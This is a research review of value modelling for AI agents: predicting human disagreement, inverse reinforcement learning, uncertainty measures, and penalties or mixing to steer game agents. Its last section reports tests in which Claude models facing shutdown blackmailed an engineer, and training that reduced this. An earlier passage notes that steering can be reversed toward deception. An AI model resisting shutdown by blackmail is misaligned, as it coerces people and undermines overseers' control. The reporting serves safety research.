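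Someone then chooses a jury by assigning twelve seats to kinds of people. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median jury's verdict. When 16 online moderators designed juries, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on about 14% of comments. The care assistant's developers could seat eight patients and four relatives, then check whether the verdict changes with six patients and six relatives. They would have to specify whose values count by giving each group a number of seats. But the simulated jurors only vote, while real jurors could discuss the case and find a compromise.

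Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested a simpler design on 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labeled for moral content such as care or loyalty. One version adds a fixed adjustment for each rater,

scores for text i and rater j = s<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>

where s<sub>i</sub> is the shared score for each label and b<sub>j</sub> is the rater's general tendency to use it. A fuller version gives each rater their own weights on the features of the text. The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which penalizes both missed labels and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. F1 on individual answers rose from 62.6 without information about the rater to 66.8 with the adjustment and 72.8 with separate weights. Simply counting how often each rater had used each label worked about as well as the learned adjustment, so the simple version may capture labeling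 habits more than moral outlook.

The fuller version did worse than the ordinary model at predicting the combined label for a tweet. Gordon and colleagues had found the opposite. Averaging their predictions for individuals gave an error of 0.27 on a group's verdict, against 0.41 for the standard model. One important difference is that Gordon and colleagues averaged the predictions for the ten people who had rated each comment, while Ren and colleagues averaged all 23 raters, including some who had never labeled tweets on that subject. A rater model is probably more reliable at predicting the verdict of a defined panel than what people in general think. Developers should test its combined verdicts separately from its individual predictions.

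Storing a history for every rater also raises privacy concerns. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, need only the rater's demographic group a and the group t that a post is about. Their model adjusts its reading of the text x for both groups. To reach one verdict, it picks the label y with the highest value of

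Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a, t) × P(y | x, a, t)

where π(a, t) is the weight of group a's view on posts about group t, and the weights for each t add up to 1. On hate speech data, the model's F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged across groups, was 0.65, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for two earlier methods. When software had to guess which group a post was about, the figures fell to 0.59, 0.49 and 0.45. The new model also caught toxic posts more evenly: the gap in detection rates between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.17, against 0.23 and 0.29.

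In these tests, only the targeted group's raters had any weight. The results therefore show that the model can predict one group's view, but they are little evidence of how well it combines conflicting views. Still, the formula makes the choice of weights visible, so if the developers give patients a weight of 1 and relatives a weight of 0, anyone can see that they chose to exclude the relatives' views.

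Written profiles are an alternative to both personal histories and demographic groups. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) used a language model to infer a description of a rater's values from their past judgments. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in those judgments. Clusters of raters with similar profiles predicted answers far better than the same number of demographic groups. A rater could also read their own profile and object to it.

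### Naming the values at stake

Other models describe the considerations in a case instead of the people who judge it. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 everyday situations. They used the resulting 218,000 entries, a dataset called ValuePrism, to train a smaller model, Kaleido. For a new action, Kaleido generates a list of values and estimates how relevant each is and whether it supports or opposes the action. It can also produce an overall verdict:

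V(action) = Σ<sub>v</sub> relevance of v × direction of v

Suppose the model returned two values for telling the daughter: privacy, with relevance 0.9 and direction −0.8, and care for the man's health, with relevance 0.8 and direction +0.7. The total would be −0.72 + 0.56 = −0.16, slightly against telling her. Someone who thinks privacy shouldn't count here can set its weight to zero, which changes the total to +0.56, in favor of telling her.

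Three human checkers unanimously approved 91% of the entries they saw, and people suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time. The low rate of suggestions is only limited evidence that the lists were complete, because approving a plausible list is easier than noticing what it lacks. A more serious problem is that the relevance scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who considered a value relevant, because Kaleido had learned to predict which values GPT-4 would list, not which ones people care about. The formula uses these scores as weights, so Kaleido is better at listing considerations than at weighing them. Its verdicts on moral judgments from ETHICS were right 78% of the time, compared with 86% for Delphi, which had been trained on human verdicts. Kaleido's verdicts were more evenly split on cases that people found ambiguous or controversial, although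 it had not been trained to detect such cases.

The weights could come from people instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) scores each response on written definitions of six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) and fits a separate weight on each for every rater:

R<sub>n</sub>(response) = w<sub>n</sub> · φ(response)

where φ lists the six scores and w<sub>n</sub> is rater n's weights. Six numbers per person are easy to inspect and don't require much data. But privacy is not among the six, so the man's wish for secrecy would affect the score only if the model counted breaking it as, say, emotional harm. The criteria in CoVal are specific to each prompt and would avoid this, but a weight that a rater gives to a criterion for one prompt may not carry over to the next.

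### Similarity and safe learning

A home assistant would have to learn its user's values partly from feedback, and could do harm while it learns. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, examined whether this learning goes better when a model groups actions the way people do. Suppose a user scolds the assistant for mentioning his diagnosis to a neighbor. If the assistant represents telling his daughter about his pills as a similar action, it will avoid both. If it groups actions by surface wording, it may treat "tell the daughter about the pills" as similar to "tell the daughter about dinner" instead.

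In one version of their learner, the predicted score of an untried action is

ŷ = k<sup>T</sup> K<sup>−1</sup> y

where y is the scores of the actions already tried, K is how similar those are to each other, and k is how similar the new action is to each of them. Wynn and colleagues collected people's moral ratings of 50 short actions and their judgments of how similar the actions were. They took rival similarity judgments from 20 language and embedding models. In each of 1,000 rounds, an agent chose among ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a score that reflected the human rating. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

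Agents that used more human-like similarities took fewer immoral actions while learning and chose better actions afterward. The same pattern appeared for nearly all of the ten kinds of rating tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was an action's difficulty, where more human-like similarities did not significantly improve choices among new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends too much on the individual. The same problem could affect personal assistants, because the other ratings were averages over about 20 Americans, and a user's values may be just as individual.

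The models with human-like similarities may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarities directly in a simulation, and performance fell. But they had calculated the uncorrupted similarities from the moral scores, so the similarities already contained much of what the agent had to learn. The agents learned from few actions, but 1,000 rounds of feedback is far more than an elderly man is likely to give.

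### Learning from behavior

People also reveal something about their values by what they do when nobody is asking. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's behavior and infers a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain it. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational:

P(action) is proportional to e<sup>β × Q(action)</sup>

where Q is the total reward an action leads to and β is how reliably the person picks the best one. With two actions this is Bradley-Terry again. If the man leaves his pills untouched on most mornings, the method concludes that he prefers to go without them. If he actually keeps forgetting, every further morning makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

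*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyzes this problem. It models a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it. In the simplest example, R is +1 for leaving the pills and −1 for taking them.

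| Explanation | Leaving the pills | Taking the pills | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer of R | +1 | −1 | Highest reward | Leaves them |
| Perfect minimizer of −R | −1 | +1 | Lowest reward | Leaves them |

In the first row he gets what he wants, and in the second he wants the pills and always does the opposite. The two explanations predict the same action in every situation, so observing him more can't show which is right. An assistant that acted on the wrong one would work directly against him. Any reward function can fit any behavior if it is paired with the right planner.

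The first two rows are about equally simple, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, so a scientist's usual preference for the simplest explanation can't decide between them. Some useless explanations are also simpler than any realistic one, for example that the man values nothing and just behaves this way. A realistic account of a person has to include a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that realistic accounts are more complex than useless ones as a conjecture, and they acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the explanation. Someone could design a language that makes the realistic account the shortest, but only if they already knew which account was realistic.

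### Assumptions that restore the answer

One reply is that observers always start with some assumptions, and assuming a particular planner removes most of the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that, in general, two reward functions are indistinguishable exactly when the assumed planner would produce the same behavior from both. It applies this rule to agents whose preferences can change as a reward gets closer, like someone who resolves every evening to take his pills and skips them every morning.

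The answer therefore depends on whether the assumption is right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under each of the most common assumptions, and give exact conditions for how far real behavior can depart from an assumption before the inferences become faulty. Some researchers have instead inferred a person's preferences and biases together, choosing the biases from a short list that includes, for example, shortsighted planning. This works if the list includes the right bias, so for a person who forgets to take their pills, it would have to include forgetting.

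Another reply is that people constantly infer what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share beliefs, which observation alone can't supply, about what counts as a reasonable goal or an obvious mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Developers can write some of them into a model. For example, they could assume that people usually don't want to be ill, or that a patient missed a dose by mistake if he sincerely says he forgot it. Assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose reward function it doesn't know, also need such assumptions.

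The second assumption connects behavior to the surveys and interviews that the other methods use. Strictly speaking, saying "I forgot" is also behavior, and a perfect minimizer might say the opposite of what would help him. Dismissing this possibility is reasonable, but the grounds come from general knowledge of people, not from the man's record.

The result is less of a problem for a model that only predicts judgments, because such a model doesn't have to separate values from mistakes. If it predicts that 60% of people will object, its developers can check by asking more people. The assistant would likewise learn more about why the pills are still there by asking the man than by watching him for another month. It would have to assume that he usually answers honestly, but this is a much weaker assumption than that he always does what he wants.

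## Telling the model's ignorance from human disagreement

Suppose the care assistant's value model predicts that 60% of people would rather keep the man's secret than tell his daughter. That prediction could come from a survey in which three of five people chose secrecy, or one in which 600 of 1,000 did. The prediction would be about the same either way, but the developers would have too little data only if they had asked five people.

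To measure the difference, they can start by treating every possible share of the population as equally likely (a uniform prior) and then update on the answers. If k of n raters choose secrecy, the estimated share m and its standard deviation are

m = (k + 1) / (n + 2)  and  √( m(1 − m) / (n + 3) )

| Answers for secrecy | Estimated share | Standard deviation | Chance that the true share is outside 43–87.5% |
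|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 57% | 0.17 | About 25% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 0.015 | Practically zero |

The last column uses the range in which the best action is to persuade the man to tell his daughter himself. After the small survey, there is about a one in four chance that the assistant should do something else.

Uncertainty about the next person's answer has two parts:

variance of the next answer = variance of the true share + average of (share × (1 − share))

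The variance of the true share measures the model's ignorance, and the other term measures human disagreement. Ignorance makes up an eighth of the total variance with five raters and about a thousandth with 1,000.

Good calibration doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from its own ignorance or from human disagreement. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that a rater will choose secrecy in each of 1,000 different cases, the developers ask one rater about each, and 600 choose secrecy. The model is perfectly calibrated. But people could be split 60–40 on every case, or they could unanimously favor secrecy in 600 cases and unanimously oppose it in the other 400, with the model unable to distinguish between those cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) credits Baan and colleagues with identifying the problem that ordinary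 calibration conflates a model's confidence with variation among people.

### Measuring ignorance

A value model also has to predict judgments about cases nobody has rated. The usual substitute for counting raters in these cases is an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, but elsewhere their predictions depend more on their starting points.

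If five models all predict 60% for secrecy, all the uncertainty counts as disagreement among people. If they predict 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 25%, the average is still 60%, but the variance between the models is 0.085 out of a total of 0.24, so about a third of the uncertainty counts as the models' ignorance.

A cheaper method keeps one language model fixed and puts a Bayesian output layer on top. The language model turns each option into a list of numbers, z, and the layer computes a weighted sum of them as the score. Instead of a single best set of weights, the layer keeps a probability distribution over weights, which gives each score an uncertainty of

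u = √(z<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> z)

where H adds up the differences between the options that raters compared in training. If many comparisons varied a particular feature, H is large in that direction and u is small. With a single feature, four times as many comparisons would roughly halve u. An option with features that the training comparisons never varied gets a large u. In this simplified version, raters' answers don't enter H at all, only which options they compared, so u measures how well the data cover a case and is unaffected by how divided people are about it.

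*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares this layer with three other methods for reward models. One is an ensemble of 20 small networks that share a language model. Another trains eight sets of lightweight adjustments to the language model's own layers. The third runs a single model 20 times, with random parts switched off each time.

Each method produces a score and an interval around it. The researchers count a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two options don't overlap, and they rank methods by

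CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

where W is the share of pairs a model orders correctly, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs that it gets confidently right and confidently wrong. For a model that orders 80% of pairs correctly, one more confident error costs as much as about 2.3 more confident correct answers gain. The researchers also measured calibration, both of the predicted probabilities and of their upper and lower bounds.

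They trained models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on a standard benchmark. The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. Models did better when they started from a reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons than from a general language model, especially when the method kept the language model fixed. Most earlier studies had used general models. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

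These results are useful for choosing a method, but the ranking score partly mixes the model's ignorance with human disagreement. If people are evenly split between two options, a well-trained model gives the options nearly equal scores, and their intervals overlap however much data the model has. The ranking score then counts a well-measured split as low confidence. *RewardUQ* also assumes that the random element in the Bradley-Terry formula captures all the variation in people's answers, so it can't distinguish lasting disagreement from careless clicking.

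### Disagreement hidden in preference data

Disagreement is easiest to measure when several people rate the same case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the model's ignorance by the spread of predictions across an ensemble, and human disagreement by the spread of several raters' scores. Training a model on several people's ratings of each case also helps it predict disagreement in new cases. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.785 for a model trained on such ratings and 0.523 for one trained without them.

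Preference datasets often contain only anonymous choices between two options. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of hidden context, which is anything that affects those choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is, how they read the instructions, or their mood that day. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it.

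| Action | Points from privacy group (60%) | Points from safety group (40%) | Average points | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −5 |
| Persuade him to tell her himself | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.6 |
| Tell the daughter | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | −2 |

This explains why the Bradley-Terry model ranked secrecy first in the man's case. The result follows from how the model fits its scores r. If raters see every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each option a,

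Σ<sub>c</sub> 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>a</sub> − r<sub>c</sub>)</sup>) = Σ<sub>c</sub> (share of raters who choose a over c)

where the sums run over the other options. The right side is the option's average points. For secrecy it is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The left side rises with r<sub>a</sub>, so an option with more points needs a higher score. The safety group's −20 for keeping the secret has no effect beyond putting that option last.

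Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than half of the safety group pretended to prefer persuasion to telling the daughter, persuasion would overtake secrecy, and the group would get an option it rates +1 instead of one it rates −20. The result also depends on which options the survey includes. Suppose the survey added "drop the daughter a hint", which the privacy group ranks just above telling her and the safety group ranks just above secrecy. Persuasion would then beat secrecy by 2.0 points to 1.8, even though nobody's favorite had changed.

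Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the problem goes away when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The model's ranking then matches the ranking by expected value. That condition doesn't hold in the man's case, because opinions vary widely about secrecy and hardly at all about persuasion. They also prove that no method can always recover the expected-value ranking from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't treat expected value as the obvious ideal, since it can give great influence to a small group with extreme views.

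They propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each option. One version fits a bell curve. The other assigns probabilities to a series of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent raters split into two camps. Given the ratings in the man's case, the standard deviation would be about 12 points for keeping the secret, 10 for telling the daughter and 0.5 for persuasion. An agent could use these figures to identify the contentious options.

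To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the less harmful one. The model wasn't told which question a rater had answered. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the replies themselves explained:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within each option)

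With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the method can detect a hidden difference between raters, at least when it is as large as the difference between judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness.

Later work has made the predicted spread more trustworthy. Fang and colleagues proved that pairwise choices can't determine the averages and spreads. They also found that the two are strongly correlated in a bell-curve model trained only on such choices, so the spread adds little information. Adding their threshold questions weakened the correlation, and half of the threshold labels were enough for nearly the full gain in accuracy.

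Careless answers can look like real disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits one reward model while allowing raters to differ in how reliably they choose, and estimates the uncertainty of the result. This helps with unreliable raters, but a model with one set of scores for everyone could classify raters who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable.

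A predicted spread doesn't measure the model's ignorance. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that their method doesn't model uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread can remain even with unlimited data. Developers who want to measure both ignorance and disagreement could train an ensemble of these models. The spread within each model's prediction would estimate disagreement, and the differences between the models would estimate ignorance.

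### Matching stated confidence to the human split

Language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. By default, training makes them overconfident about contested cases, because each case comes with a single merged label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, a model should learn the distribution of their answers as the truth. It calls such disagreement "epistemic uncertainty", a term most papers reserve for ignorance.

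Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two language models with 8 billion parameters to give a label, a reason and a confidence score. The tasks were detecting sarcasm, positive or negative sentiment, and offensive language. In the first stage, the models learned from written examples. Cases on which people agreed counted more toward learning the label, while divided cases counted more toward learning the reasons, which included why people might disagree. In the second stage, the models produced several answers to each case and received a reward for good reasons plus

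1 − |predicted share − actual share of raters|

where the predicted share comes from the stated confidence. A model that is 90% confident a post is offensive earns 0.7 if only 60% of raters agreed.

Ordinary training on majority labels left one of the models, Qwen-3, with an average gap of 20–25 percentage points between its stated confidence and the human split. The new method reduced the gap to 15–16 points without making the labels less accurate. Most of the improvement came from adding reasons and confidence scores to the training examples, which alone cut the gap to 16–17 points.

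The remaining gap may be mostly noise in the human data. Each text had only three to six raters. If people are truly split 60–40, the share among five raters will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average, so even a model that predicted the true split exactly would appear to be off by that much.

The method worked much less well on unfamiliar tasks. After training on sarcasm, Qwen-3's confidence correlated at 0.70 with the human split on new sarcasm cases. When Lu and colleagues trained it on sentiment or offensive language instead, the correlation on sarcasm was about 0.35, compared with 0.34 before any training. The average gap shrank, so the model was less overconfident overall, but it had hardly improved at identifying which cases divide people. An assistant trained on disputes about rude comments might learn to sound cautious without being able to predict that people disagree about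 medical secrets.

Once a model has learned to state 60% confidence when people are split 60–40, developers can no longer use that number to tell whether the model can predict people's judgments. It might also state 60%, or even 90%, when it cannot predict how people would judge a case. Developers would need a second number that measures the uncertainty in the model's estimate of the split.

### Calibration within groups of values

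A prediction can also be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose 90% of people who emphasize privacy would object to telling the daughter, but only 15% of those who emphasize safety would. If 60% of raters emphasize privacy and 40% emphasize safety, then 60% of all raters would object (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6). A model that predicts 60% for both groups is calibrated overall, but 30 points too low for the privacy group and 45 points too high for the safety group.

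Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, train models to be calibrated within groups, which they form by clustering the reasons attached to judgments, by using a psychologist's list of ten universal values, or by the raters' demographics. The model learns a separate adjustment for each group. For ratings, training also penalizes a mismatch between a group's predicted and actual answers. For choices between two replies, each group instead has its own setting for how strongly a difference in the replies' scores predicts the choice.

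The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 for an overconfident one. On ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations and the values at stake, the average slope across the ten universal values was 0.42 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.98 for the new method. Two other methods that also used the groups reached 0.77 and 0.93. The comparison with those two is fairer, because knowing that a judgment is about privacy helps a lot in predicting it.

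An agent wouldn't have that hint, since nobody has judged its case yet. It could still ask for a prediction for each group and learn that the privacy group would object and the safety group mostly wouldn't. For the care assistant, this is more informative than a single figure of 60%.

The guarantee is weakest for rare values. Parappan and Henao trained a model on groups formed from people's reasons and tested it on the ten universal values. The model was well calibrated for the common values but poorly calibrated for those that barely appeared in the data. They couldn't assess calibration for one value because it had very few judgments, all with the same answer.

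### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

This helps an agent only if the two measures respond to different things. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, checked this with photographs of faces, using ten people's opinions on each expression. They trained an ensemble of five image models and split its uncertainty into disagreement and ignorance. They compared the disagreement measure with how divided people were, and tested whether the ignorance measure rose when they blurred or otherwise corrupted the pictures.

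The disagreement measure had a correlation of 0.66 with actual disagreement, but the ignorance measure's correlation with it was also high, at 0.59. The two measures overlap heavily, perhaps because models trained from different starting points also give different predictions for faces that people find ambiguous. The ignorance measure was higher for a badly corrupted image than for a clean one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

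Even this imperfect separation was useful. Inoshita and Ueno's rule rejected images on which the model's ignorance was high and reported the remaining ambiguous ones as ambiguous. When set to reject the same share of unfamiliar images as a rule based on a single score, it kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous but familiar faces. If the care assistant could do the same, it would recognize a familiar controversy about medical secrets without treating it as a gap in its knowledge. Moral cases may be harder, though, because we can't make a dilemma unfamiliar by blurring it, as we can with an image.

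The more dangerous failure is an ensemble that agrees on a wrong answer. Its models start from different random numbers, but they usually learn from the same data and often share a language model. Suppose nearly all the secrets in the training data were about surprise parties and old romances. Every model might then predict that 90% of people would keep the man's secret, and the small spread between the predictions would make them look reliable. Training more models on the same data wouldn't help. It also wouldn't reveal that the developers had surveyed only relatives, because the ensemble can be right about relatives and uninformative about patients.

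A Bayesian output layer has a similar weakness. It can detect an unfamiliar case only if the fixed model beneath it represents the case as unusual. If that model turns "he has stopped taking his heart medicine" into nearly the same numbers as "he has stopped taking his vitamins", the layer will assign low uncertainty to both. Inoshita and Ueno tried a related Bayesian method on top of a fixed image model, and the method's measure of ignorance didn't respond to corrupted images. They had to retrain each model in full to get a useful signal.

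Developers can look for these blind spots by leaving a whole subject, such as medical secrets, out of the training data and checking whether the ignorance measure rises on cases about that subject. If the models predict those cases badly but still agree with each other, their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right about other subjects the developers forgot to include.

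## Letting the model's verdict change what an agent does

A value model's predictions affect an agent's behavior only if developers connect them to how the agent chooses its actions. Developers can use the predictions to penalize certain actions during training, so that the agent learns to do its task without those actions. They can also leave the training unchanged and adjust the agent's choices as it makes them. If the agent is a language model, they can instead train it on written values and have it reason about those values in words.

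### A penalty during training

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested an early artificial conscience in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Students spent six months labelling the morally significant events in over 400,000 lines of the games' source code. Each label has a severity from 1 to 3, with murder rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The games' own scoring was a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs were immoral.

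The agent used a language model to suggest possible actions, and learned by trial and error a value Q for each one, which estimates the points that will follow. The conscience changed this value to

Q′(action) = Q(action) − γ × [f(action) > τ]

where f is a classifier's score for how immoral the action is, τ is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, which was large enough to amount to a ban. The classifier had learned from ETHICS, and its input was only a short sentence such as "I take the wallet", with no information about whose wallet it was.

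The conscience reduced immorality, the total severity of an agent's immoral actions in one episode, by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The agents completed about as much of the games as before, 3.64% compared with 3.68%. However, agents that complete less than 4% of a game rarely have to choose between winning and behaving well, so this is weak evidence that moral behavior doesn't reduce performance. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality of 14.12. Two of the 25 games account for about half of the average reduction in immorality.

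When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the classifier with their own labels, immorality fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining immorality came from the classifier's mistakes. A penalty proportional to the classifier's score, without a threshold, left immorality at 2.42 and reduced completion to 3.08%, because small errors in the score now affected every choice. Another version subtracted half a point from the agent's reward after each immoral action. Even with perfect labels, its immorality was 1.26, compared with 0.13 for the ban, perhaps because an agent can earn back half a point. But a penalty applied after the action can take the consequences into account.

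A threshold on how many people object also ignores how strongly they object. Suppose the care assistant's conscience bans any action that more than half of people would call wrong. It would ban telling the daughter, because the 60% who put privacy first oppose it, and allow keeping the secret, which only 40% oppose. But keeping the secret has the lower expected value, −5 against −2. If the conscience instead banned actions with an expected value below zero, it would rule out both and leave the option of persuading the man to tell her himself.

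### Mixing at decision time

Retraining an agent whenever its values need adjusting is slow. The alternative is to keep the trained agent and mix its preferences with the value model's each time it acts:

P(action) = (1 − a) × P<sub>task</sub>(action) + a × P<sub>value</sub>(action)

P<sub>task</sub> is the probability that the agent would take the action if it cared only about its task, P<sub>value</sub> is the probability the value model assigns to that action, and *a* sets how much the value model counts.

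Suppose the assistant has to choose between telling the daughter and keeping quiet. Its task is to get the man to take his medicine, so without the value model it would tell her with probability 0.7. The value model assigns 0.4 to telling her. If the value model's weight, a, is 0.5, the combined probability of telling her is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. Telling her remains more likely than keeping quiet until a reaches 2/3, where 0.7 − 0.3a = 0.5.

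Even at a = 1, the assistant would tell the daughter in 40% of such cases, because it draws its action at random from these probabilities. Two men with the same secret could therefore be treated differently by chance. If the assistant always took the likelier action, the value model would have no effect until a passed 2/3, and would then fully determine the action. Mixing also prevents the value model from ruling out an action. If it gave telling her a probability of zero, the assistant would still tell her 35% of the time at a = 0.5.

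Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested mixing on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, stealing and other violations. They trained an agent to score points in each game, and used other games to train a separate classifier for each kind of violation. For each decision, they converted the classifier's scores into probabilities, which were higher for actions less likely to be violations. These probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier recommends something even when every option is bad.

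| Agent | Game points (% of maximum) | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Mixed, a = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Mixed, a = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Mixed, a = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

At a = 0.5, mixing reduced violations from 162 to 100, but the agent also lost about half of its points. At a = 1, the agent played no better than one that chose at random, and it committed only 5% fewer violations.

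Much of the reduction in violations may have little to do with ethics. Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the steering to favor violations. At a = 0.2, the reversed agent scored 19.3 points with 108 violations, almost the same as the agent steered away from violations. Violations fell by about a third in both cases. This is probably because the original agent earned many of its points through violations and any interference with its choices disrupts its plans. Mixing in random choices would be a useful comparison.

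Steering did change the behavior it targeted. Each run targeted one kind of violation, while the totals in the table count all kinds. At a = 0.8, deception was at 71 when the researchers steered against it and 159 when they steered toward it. But steering against one violation can encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because deceit is often available in the games as a milder alternative to violence. If developers steered the care assistant only against revealing secrets, it might start lying to the daughter.

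The classifiers labeled 88.8% of actions correctly, but accuracy is a weak measure when a violation is rare. Only about 100 of nearly 20,000 actions were examples of killing, so a classifier that never flagged killing would have been right more than 99% of the time. The researchers wanted to miss as few violations as possible, and the classifiers caught 89.6% of them on average, but with many false alarms. The figures for stealing imply about 15 false alarms for every real theft. An agent that avoids harmless actions because of false alarms loses points without behaving any better.

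The agent trained with a conscience, using a penalty like the one in Jiminy Cricket, scored 27.7 points with 106 violations. Mixing at a = 0.2 led to the same number of violations but only 19.2 points. An agent that learns under a penalty can look for another route to the points, while mixing interrupts a plan that the agent learned without the penalty. Adding mixing at a = 0.2 to the agent with a conscience lowered its points to 18.3 and its violations only to 104. The size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain because they used different classifiers and results varied widely between the ten games. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent loses much less of its score by behaving well when it can practice good behavior. A care assistant that had only learned to call relatives would probably be bad at persuasion, even if its value model recommended it.

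Mixing is still attractive because developers can adjust an agent quickly by changing the value of a, without retraining anything. This also makes mixing easier to abuse. Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent with a conscience toward deception at a = 0.8, which raised its deception from 98 to 162, above that of the agent trained only for points.

### Values that an agent reasons about in text

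Penalties and mixing both reduce a moral judgment to a number. A language model can also consider the details, for example that the man asked for secrecy and that his daughter has promised not to interfere. Just telling the model to act morally may not change its behavior much. When Mujtaba and colleagues told Llama 2, a small and now old language model, to play as a moral person, its violations fell only from 104 to 97.

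Developers can go further by training a model on an account of the values they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document of about 20,000 words, describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave and what values they should have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how Anthropic uses the document to train Claude both from examples and from rewards.

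A model may not act on a long document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training text change behavior. They put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model facing shutdown could blackmail an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, on average, across three such tests. That fell to 15% after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations, and to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for refusing.

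Training on advice used data even more efficiently. In these examples, the assistant helps a user think through an ethical dilemma but faces no temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens (units of text, usually short words or parts of words) of advice lowered the rate to about 1%, while matching that result with refusals that included reasons took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so the subject of the examples cannot explain the improvement.

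Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

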